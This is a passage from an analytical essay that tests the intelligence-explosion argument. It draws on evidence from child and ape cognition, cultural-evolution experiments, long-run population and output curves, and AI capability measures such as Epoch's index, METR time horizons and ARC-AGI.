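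*Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (de Waal et al., 2008) objected that humans ran all the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also heard spoken instructions and sat with a parent, who might have cued them unintentionally. Herrmann and colleagues replied that, of these differences, only the tester's species could explain why the apes did badly on the social tasks in particular. They cited the one study that had directly compared human and ape demonstrators, which found no difference. One study is weak evidence, and Haun (2016) still thought that matching both the demonstrators and the barriers between them and the learners might reveal more similarity between children and apes.

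The comparison also changes as children get older. *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues) compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos in the same age range. The two-year-olds were about level with the apes on physical tasks, but the four-year-olds were well ahead. The children may have used their social skills to learn about the physical world from other people, or a general ability may mature late. It would be unethical to raise children without culture to find out which explanation is right.

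### The wheel experiment

Someone has to make the improvements that other people copy. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested how much understanding this takes. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass started.

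In 14 chains of five students, each student had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds, and the maximum possible was about 154. Yet on a ten-question test of which of two wheels would be faster, the average score went from 4.60 to 4.47, so understanding had not improved.

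In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same pace. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they mostly tried arrangements that fit the theory.

The test of understanding has drawn the most criticism. For every pair of wheels, it offered the answer "no difference", which was never correct. François Osiurak and colleagues suspected that students expected each answer to be right about equally often, which would have lowered their scores. They repeated the experiment in Lyon without that option and with longer tests. In their version, they report in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, understanding rose along with wheel speed.

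The students also understood something from the start, since their original scores were above the 3.3 out of ten expected from random guessing among three answers. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin says that learners "do not tinker at random". Derex and colleagues agree that the students' intuitions about where to put the weights certainly sped up the improvement. Robert Boyd, one of the team, still thinks the evidence on balance favours the cultural explanation.

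In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report a third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. They saw the same general rise in speed, but argue that the task records only what people do, not how they think. They consider social learning and causal reasoning inseparable and think the two probably evolved together.

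The experiment does support a modest version of the claim about total capacity. A group improved a tool a good deal, although its later members were presumably no cleverer than its first. But nobody compared chains of more and less able people, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster better minds would have found the best wheel.

### Tool loss in Tasmania

Copying can also fail, and Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. The roughly 4,000 people living there when Europeans arrived had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both had disappeared from the archaeological record by about 3,000 years ago.

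Henrich's explanation doesn't involve any fall in intelligence. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and a few turn out better than the original. A larger group makes more attempts and so has a better chance of a lucky one. From one generation to the next, the average skill z changes by

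Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners. If α is seven times β, a group needs about 620 learners to keep the skill from declining. If it is nine times β, the group needs about 4,600. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the first skill and slowly lose the second, even if its members stayed exactly as clever as before. Michael Kremer's model of population and technology likewise makes progress depend on the number of people.

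Dwight Read and other critics answered that toolkits depend mainly on the environment, and that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the way they lived. Michelle Kline and Boyd tested the population theory in 2010 by comparing tools for fishing and gathering seafood in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. The overall pattern supports Henrich, but it has exceptions. For example, the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, fewer than the 24 on Santa Cruz, with 3,600.

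In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that such models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people learn, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't consistently show the predicted link. Henrich and other supporters replied that the theory concerns how many people can learn from one another, which may differ from the number living in a place. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody recorded who learned from whom in prehistoric Tasmania. If the critics are right, the environment explains more of the difference in tools and population explains less, but neither explanation requires a difference in intelligence.

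### Rising test scores

IQ tests provide about a century of data on human intelligence to compare with the record of technology. Most of the data show the steady rise that Hanson cited, known as the Flynn effect. At three points a decade, the gains add up to 30 points over a century. Taken literally, this leads to the absurd conclusion that the average person of the 1920s would score about 70 by today's standards, near the level psychologists associate with intellectual disability.

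The gains also varied by type of test. In a 2015 review, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek found that scores rose by about four points a decade on tests of abstract reasoning and about two on tests of learned knowledge. James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, thought that modern life had taught people to use abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the expected answer is that both are mammals. A person can learn to answer this way at school without any improvement in the brain's abilities.

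Scores have since fallen in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that scores in Norway also rose and later fell among brothers from the same families. This suggests that the causes were environmental. Schooling and other products of society can therefore raise measured intelligence, so the scores partly reflect what Jebari and Lundborg call techne. If we can't determine from a century of tests how much more intelligent people have become, we are unlikely to be able to do so from skull volumes over 300,000 years.

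### Ability, numbers and copying

The evidence can still partly separate individual ability from the number of people and how well they copy. Since brains reached their modern size, most of the growth in technology has probably come from larger populations and better ways of sharing knowledge. Apes, which lack human brains, also learn from one another but accumulate very little, which suggests that individual ability matters too. The three influences multiply each other. Writing only helps a species that can read, for example, and even a genius has to start from nothing without anyone to learn from. We therefore can't give each influence a fixed share of the credit.

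Yudkowsky considers the possibility that our great advantage over chimpanzees came from crossing a threshold once, when we became able to accumulate knowledge. A machine smarter than us might then gain a much smaller advantage over us. He replies that we may be only 1 percent of the way past that threshold, since people still can't transfer a complete skill from one head to another. He also asks why printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing if we had already taken the important step. Printing is a good example of how copying could still improve, but it improved the sharing of knowledge without changing brains, so it is stronger evidence for the role of total capacity than for the role of intelligence.

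Human history contains no example of the loop in Good's argument, because no society could redesign its own brains. It could have gone exactly as it did whether or not Chalmers's proportionality thesis is true.

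## Evidence from long-run series of population, output and technology

Nobody recorded how intelligent people were in the past, but there are estimates of very mixed quality for population and output. Both have grown at a rising percentage rate over the past 10,000 years. Forecasters have been fitting curves to these estimates since 1960, and some of the curves reach infinity within a human lifetime of their publication.

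### The population curve

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until a critical date. The best fit put that date in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's title gives it as Friday 13 November, partly as a joke. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost the simplest kind of hyperbola, in which each doubling of the population takes half of the time left before the critical date. The typical error was about 7 percent.

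In most species, crowding slows population growth because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that because people can communicate, a larger human population works as a larger coalition against nature and therefore grows faster.

World population stayed near the curve for decades. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, reports that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the date. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and it had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). In 1994 the formula required growth of 3 percent a year, while the actual rate was about 1.5 percent. Population was still ahead that year only because it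 had run ahead of the curve earlier. For November 2025, a year before the critical date, the formula gives 179 billion people, while the actual population was about 8.2 billion.

Growth stopped accelerating because richer people had fewer children. For most of history, more food meant more surviving children, who grew up to have and copy ideas, some of which produced more food. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy attributes the change to the demographic transition, the shift to small families as countries develop, which from the late nineteenth century stopped higher output from increasing the supply of labour. Capital and technology could still feed each other, but without a growing supply of people their returns were too weak to keep growth accelerating. Biological limits would soon have stopped the acceleration anyway. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population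 doubling times much shorter than ten to twenty years would need radical changes in fertility, and by 2000 the formula required the population to double in about thirteen years.

### Kremer's separated regions

In 1993, Michael Kremer extended the population argument back to one million BC. He usually assumed that income stayed near subsistence, so better technology led to a larger population. According to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer found that the population growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.22, so doubling the population multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3. That estimate uses data only up to 1960, just before the pattern stopped holding.

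Kremer's comparison of regions is more informative than his curve because it doesn't depend on precise dates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several inhabited regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology, and so supported denser populations, by the time contact resumed. Around 1500, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4, and Australia and Tasmania about 0.03 each. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out.

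The order is roughly right, although Tasmania, with about a hundredth of Australia's area, should have ranked well below it. Five regions is also a very small sample, and they differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. But their inhabitants had much the same brains, so technology diverged enormously among people of similar intelligence, whether the cause was population or environment.

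### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson doubts that one smooth curve describes this history. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years and fitted several exponential curves in succession. Growth is steady within each mode and speeds up when a new one takes over. His preferred fit has three:

| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes the largest part | Speed relative to the mode before |
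|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. The lower error is partly due to having more adjustable parameters.

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next jump resembled the earlier ones. Output would double about every one to two weeks, and judging by how much the economy grew during each earlier mode, the jump was already due in 1976 or 1996. Hanson (2000) is more cautious about the evidence in the abstract of the version dated December 2000, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. By 2023 he expected doublings every few months or faster, starting sometime in the next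 few centuries.

World output has recently grown more slowly than Hanson's fit predicts. The fit gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years, but it makes the change from farming to industry so gradual that the change was only half complete in 2020. Output should then have been doubling about every twelve or thirteen years, but it took nineteen years to double between 2000 and 2019.

His forecast of the next mode also rests on two transitions between economic modes, or three if we count an earlier period in which animal brains grew. With so few cases, we can't tell whether a hundredfold jump is typical or a coincidence.

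### A curve with accidents

Roodman returned to a single curve but added random shocks. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, starting with $1.6 billion a year, or four million people living on $400 each. In his model the percentage growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Each shock affects all later growth. An early plague, for instance, might delay the wheel by a thousand years.

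When he ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BC, output reached infinity in 1527 in the median run. When he started from 2019 output, the median year was 2047, with a 95 percent range of plus or minus 16 years. The probability of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10^69, but this assumes that the model has the right form, and nobody could be nearly that certain that it does.

Roodman's own checks show that nineteenth-century growth was too fast for his model and that recent growth has been too slow. When he fitted the model to the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fit for each used all the earlier data. The four points since 1990 were all low. The shortfall has probably grown since 2019. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that runs from the output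 of 2019 to infinity in 2047 is about 55 percent above the 2019 level in 2025, but actual world output was only about a fifth higher.

Roodman still thinks steady growth needs more explaining than accelerating growth. In one of his examples, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling everything except technology doubles output, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to 4, because everybody can use the same idea at once. If people reinvest those 4 units in each input, every input goes from 2 to 6 and output goes to 36, so output grows ninefold after first growing fourfold. Standard growth models predict steady growth instead because they assume that technology and labour grow at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

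The data may not be good enough to choose between these curves. Before about 1800 output was mostly population multiplied by a subsistence income, so the two series are hardly independent, and the population figures are partly guesses. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data can't establish a smooth acceleration before modern times. One common set of estimates gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years in the first period to about 1,130 in the second. But if the population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, which is well within the possible error, growth slowed instead, with a doubling time of about 1,670 years before that date and 2,030 after it.

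In the forum discussion of Garfinkel's paper, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes. But he pointed out that episodes don't by themselves make a singularity less likely. If each of Hanson's growth modes is a hundred times faster than the last and new ones keep arriving, output still goes to infinity at a finite date. Roodman also doubted that elaborate statistics on such bad data gave more insight than ordinary argument.

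### Milestones and computers

Kurzweil built his longest series from lists of turning points that run from the first cells to the computer. He plotted the gap between each event and the next against how long ago the first of the two happened. On logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line, which he reads as a single acceleration through biology and technology.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled many of these lists, became one of Kurzweil's critics. He had treated the milestones as equally important and the shrinking gaps between them as a measure of change, but which events count as milestones, and whether they are equally important, is a matter of judgement. Modis also found that an S-curve fits the points, with the present near the middle, which would mean that change should soon slow down.

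The way people choose milestones could produce the straight line even without any acceleration. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on down to ten years. Each gap between events is then nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event, so the plot is perfectly straight. A chronicler in AD 1000 who remembered the recent past in the same disproportionate detail would have drawn the same line and found a singularity in AD 1000. Kurzweil's use of lists by many authors doesn't remove this problem, because those authors all lived at about the same time.

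Kurzweil's computing curve is much better because it measures something definite, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys. It runs from the electromechanical machines of the early twentieth century, through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, to integrated circuits. He found that the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. Growth since then has been slower. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2023 performed about 5 × 10^13 at ordinary precision, some 400 times fewer. The gap is smaller for the lower-precision arithmetic that many AI programs use. Either way, computing became vastly cheaper, but its growth rate did not keep rising as he claimed.

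### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs instead of fitting a curve to the distant past. In his model, published in its final form in 2021, an economic singularity could happen if computers, software and other information capital can readily replace labour. Several economic statistics should then start to move long before growth explodes. He checked them mainly against American data:

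- People should spend a growing share of their budgets on information goods as these get cheaper. Nordhaus found no such shift on the scale that the theory needs.
- Productivity growth should speed up. It hadn't.
- The share of national income that goes to the owners of capital should rise. It had risen.
- Capital should grow at an accelerating rate relative to output. It hadn't.
- Information capital should become a larger part of all capital. It had.
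- Wages should grow faster and faster, because the remaining human work becomes very valuable. They hadn't.

Even for the two positive signs, he estimated by simple extrapolation that a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 percent a year, was a century or more away. His data end before the present generation of AI systems came into use, so the tests measure the effects of ordinary computing. They also cover the whole economy, whose growth could lag far behind advances in machine intelligence.

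### Falling research productivity

Inventions may also get harder to make as the easier ones run out. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in 2020 by calculating research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. Thorstad reports their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, halving roughly every ten years. Moore's law continued only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold.

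Other fields show similar declines. Thorstad cites a fall in the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent, so each dollar bought about half as much yield growth.

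Thorstad counts falling research productivity against an intelligence explosion, since AI researchers would face the same rising difficulty. How much this matters depends on the technology. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That is about five doublings of capacity per doubling of effort, which agrees with the figure Davidson and colleagues report for chip technology. The returns to chip research were therefore excellent even though research productivity fell eighteenfold.

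The returns to research are much lower for technology across the whole American economy. Bloom and colleagues' estimate, as Roodman reports it, implies that doubling research effort eventually yields only about a third of a doubling in technology. That is enough to rule out runaway growth in which research effort rises only as fast as technology. It does not rule out runaway growth in output, because a richer society can also buy more machines, train more people and, at least in the past, raise more children. In Roodman's illustrative model, where higher output increases all of these, a steady level of output remains unstable even if each doubling of technology makes a given investment in research several hundred times less effective. His adaptation of Bloom's figures suggests it becomes only about eight times less effective. But the model assumes that population grows with output, and that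 relationship no longer holds.

The choice of unit therefore changes what the same study seems to show. Someone forecasting computing power can read Bloom's results as encouraging, but someone forecasting technology in general has to explain where much more research effort would come from.

### Trend or mechanism

These series all count people, output, events or devices. The closest to a measure of intelligence is the early growth mode that Hanson placed before hunting. He estimated that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the past 550 million, but he admitted that this isn't directly comparable with economic growth.

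An advocate of the intelligence explosion can therefore accept all of these series and reply that the main cause, the human brain, hardly changed while technology accelerated. This position is consistent, but it makes the series almost useless as a test of Good's argument, because they can't show whether greater intelligence would have a huge effect or none. Similarly, a farmer who gives every field the same amount of fertiliser can't tell from the harvests what a double dose would do.

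Hanson answers that we should trust trends over mechanisms that nobody has tested on familiar cases. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) objects that it is unclear when his method applies. To predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could wipe out humanity, the essay argues, we would work out what the bomb does rather than look at how long economic transitions usually take, and only by doing so would we learn that the economic trend is irrelevant. Hanson evidently replied below the essay, saying that the critic only appeals to uncertainty and offers no other basis for estimating rates.

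Hanson is right that anyone who rejects his rate should propose another. But the essay identifies a real gap in his argument, because grouping AI with farming and industry depends on a judgement about causes that the growth series can't provide.

Yudkowsky's comparison with Lucas's criticism makes a similar point. He lists about a dozen records of progress, some exponential, some slower and some with jumps, and wants a single causal model that accounts for all of them rather than a better trend to replace Hanson's. His chess example shows how this could work on a small scale. IBM's Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. A curve of hardware speed alone would have missed most of the improvement, but a model with separate terms for hardware and programming could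 have captured it. Hanson wants to see new concepts tested on familiar cases like this one. Yudkowsky did not produce a comparable model for intelligence, and he said his predictions were only qualitative.

The failed population forecast supports Yudkowsky because a trend with two thousand years of data behind it broke when its cause changed. It also supports Hanson's distrust of untested mechanisms, because von Foerster and his colleagues had a plausible mechanism that did not account for what parents would do. Even with a good fit to the data and a plausible mechanism, someone would still have had to examine separately whether more output would keep leading to more people.

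Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says the singularity was cancelled when population growth slowed, and suggests that AI may revive the singularity by turning money into researchers. Output would then increase the number of minds again, as in Hanson's model of copied workers, and Kremer's and Roodman's curves would be some guide to the resulting growth. If the new minds were also smarter, growth might be faster still, but the historical series contain no information about how much faster.

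## Whether growth in machine intelligence can be measured

Unlike human brains, AI systems have changed a great deal in a few years, and researchers can give each new system the same tests. But rising scores can show that intelligence is accelerating only if each additional point represents the same increase in intelligence.

### Rankings, intervals and true zeros

A ranking, such as the finishing order of a race, shows who was faster but not by how much. The Celsius scale has equal intervals, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. But it has no true zero, since 0 °C is just the freezing point of water. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is 100 percent in Celsius but 36 percent in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 50 and 68. In Kelvin it is 3.5 percent, and only this figure reflects the temperatures themselves, because the Kelvin scale starts from absolute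 zero.

A ranking is enough to support the claim that this year's AI system is smarter than last year's. Saying that progress was faster this year than last requires a scale with equal intervals. Saying that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person, or that its intelligence doubles every year, also requires a true zero, because these are claims about ratios. The same is true of claims of exponential or hyperbolic growth, because those terms describe percentage rates.

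A score of zero on a test means that someone got no questions right, but they may still have some ability. So, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50 percent better at maths than someone who gets 4. Equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in ability either. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, which might reflect a broad improvement or one new skill that applies to 60 similar problems. Scores can even fail to rank systems by ability, if one system solves more of the easy problems and another solves more of the hardest.

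### Thorstad's argument from computing power

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33 million-fold increase. He questions whether intelligence grew by the same factor, which would follow only if it rose in proportion to the number of transistors.

He also points to tasks where people have measured performance directly. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with results in five fields:

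| Field | Growth in computing power per year | Gain from ten times as much computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 95% | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | 51% | Error in temperature three days ahead falls by 0.33 °F |
| Protein structure | 145% | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points |

Computing power grew exponentially in each field, while results improved roughly in a straight line. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow even faster than exponentially. He invites critics of these measures to name others that show consistent exponential growth, and writes that nobody has yet named a plausible one.

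### What a straight line in Elo means

The chess and Go results look very different in other units. Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, predict how two players will share the points when they meet, with a draw counting as half a point each. If one player's rating is d points higher, the expected odds in that player's favour are

10^(d/400)

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chess programs gained 242 points from ten times the computing power, which multiplies their odds by about four. They gained 37.6 points a year on average, so their odds rose by about 24 percent a year and doubled roughly every three years. Go programs gained 84 points a year, which doubles the odds about every 17 months.

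Lewis points out that odds also have a true zero, since a player could in principle lose every game. Thorstad's own examples therefore include two measures that grew exponentially.

Thorstad's conclusion about computing power has a separate problem. If every tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds by four, the odds grow as computing power to the 0.6. This is slower than proportional growth, since doubling computing power multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. But if computing power keeps doubling at a steady pace, the odds still grow exponentially. His conclusion would follow if performance on a true ratio scale rose with the logarithm of computing power, but the Elo results don't show that.

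Part of his argument still holds. Hyperbolic growth in the odds would still require computing power to grow at a rising percentage rate, unless better algorithms made up the difference. Growth in computing power also can't be used to measure growth in intelligence, because even in chess and Go the odds grew more slowly than computing power did.

It is also doubtful whether odds of winning measure intelligence. Thompson and colleagues put the chess program Stockfish 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, which means odds of about 46 to 1, but that doesn't make Stockfish 46 times as good at chess. Lewis suggests that people can't beat the best programs largely because the programs never make a clear mistake, and that avoiding mistakes is only part of playing well.

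The weather results support Thorstad better. Forecast error has a true zero, and the error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. If we define accuracy as one divided by the error, it less than doubled, while computing power, growing about 50 percent a year, increased nearly a hundred million-fold. But weather programs solve equations for the movement of air and heat, and small gaps in the initial observations grow into large errors. The atmosphere may therefore limit the forecast more than the program does.

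The other two fields provide weaker evidence. The protein figure comes from only five systems and the drilling figure from one company. Neither score can go above 100 percent, so both must eventually level off, however intelligent the programs become.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One test can't follow AI progress for long, because it is usually too hard for early systems and too easy for later ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each system a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the system's score:

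score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If α is 1, systems one, two and three units above the difficulty should score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 tests. They can compare an old system with a new one that took none of the same tests, as long as other systems link the two sets of tests.

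The fit does not determine where the scale's zero lies or how large its unit is. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty, for instance, changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of one particular test, which gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses different units. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) and later Epoch pages put the two systems at 125.8 and 150. The improvement is 66 percent on the first scale and 19 percent on the second, so percentage growth in the index is meaningless. At best, equal differences in the index represent equal differences in capability.

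Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines instead of one, they found that the pace rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold acceleration. They advise caution because their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

Epoch's later figures are consistent with the break. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the pace after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, about 90 percent faster than before. Epoch AI's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) gives that system 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. On this index, then, progress sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

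The equal intervals depend on the formula. For tests with the same slope, it treats a rise from 50 to 73 percent as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 95 percent. Lewis objects that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well, and that if each test can have its own curve shape, the scores establish only the ranking of systems. He also points out that people write tests to separate current systems. New tests could therefore hide an acceleration, or falsely suggest one, if they covered a wider or narrower range of ability than the formula allows for.

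Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a system. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, scored higher than the index predicted on a programming test and lower on a test involving images. This is a small part of the wider dispute over whether "intelligence" refers to one thing.

### METR's time horizons

Time horizons answer Thorstad's request for an exponential measure most directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits an equation that relates the chance of success p to the time t that a person needs:

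log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here a reflects how able the system is, and b reflects how quickly its chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, and it equals 2^(a/b). If a is 4 and b is 0.5, the horizon is 2^8, or 256 minutes. If a rises by 0.5 every year and b stays the same, the horizon doubles every year, even though a grows linearly.

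Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent.

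In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Because frontier systems have reached that limit, the chart can't show whether growth has sped up again since.

One of the main authors listed further limits for METR (2026) in January:

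- The estimates are imprecise. An earlier figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95 percent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- Horizons depend on the kind of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the system has to use a computer by looking at the screen.
- Most of the longer tasks have only an estimated human time, because nobody has timed a person on them.
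- Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over. The remaining failures may be harder for people to put right.

He also expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a machine that could do everything people can do would have no limit on task length. The equation shows how this could happen without any explosion in ability. Suppose a stays at 4 while b falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then to 0.2, so that longer tasks become less of an obstacle. The horizon grows from 256 minutes to about 17 hours and then to two years of round-the-clock work. As b approaches zero, the horizon goes to infinity, but the machine's chance of success on a one-minute task stays the same, so an infinite time horizon doesn't mean infinite intelligence.

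Time has a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but doubling a task's length may not double its difficulty or raise it by any fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems succeeded at it, and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily over most of the rest of the range. Increasing a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

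Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Once shifted and rescaled, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. So the straight line on METR's usual chart, where each step up the axis is a doubling, can also represent ability that rises by a constant amount each year.

### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

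The Epoch index and time horizons both measure what a system can already do. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test to measure this. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out a rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people but hard to solve from memory or by trying every possibility.

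The foundation ARC Prize released the third version in March 2026. It uses small interactive environments that the test-taker has to explore. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures "action efficiency", the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen. To beat the test, a system must be at least as efficient as people, on average, across a private set of environments.

A count of moves has a true zero, so a system that needs half as many moves is twice as efficient in this sense. But every environment takes some minimum number of moves. If people need 60 and the minimum is 20, no system can be more than three times as efficient as they are, however intelligent it is. The measure can therefore show when machines catch up with people, but it can show little of any intelligence explosion beyond that point.

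According to ARC Prize's published results, the best system scored 0.5 percent at the benchmark's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September. That is a 125-fold increase in under six months, but much of it comes from the very low starting point, since going from 0.5 to 1 percent is already a doubling.

On the same day, ARC Prize reported a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The harness used for the higher score included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working information. ARC Prize treats the lower score, 62.7 percent, as the figure to compare with other systems, and says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, the extra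 37 points look more like a gain in techne than in intelligence, because better equipment produced them.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls its choice to measure efficiency only by counting moves an "opinionated decision". Data, time, computing power and risk are also resources, and a machine might make few moves because it does a great deal of computing between them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that the tests may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

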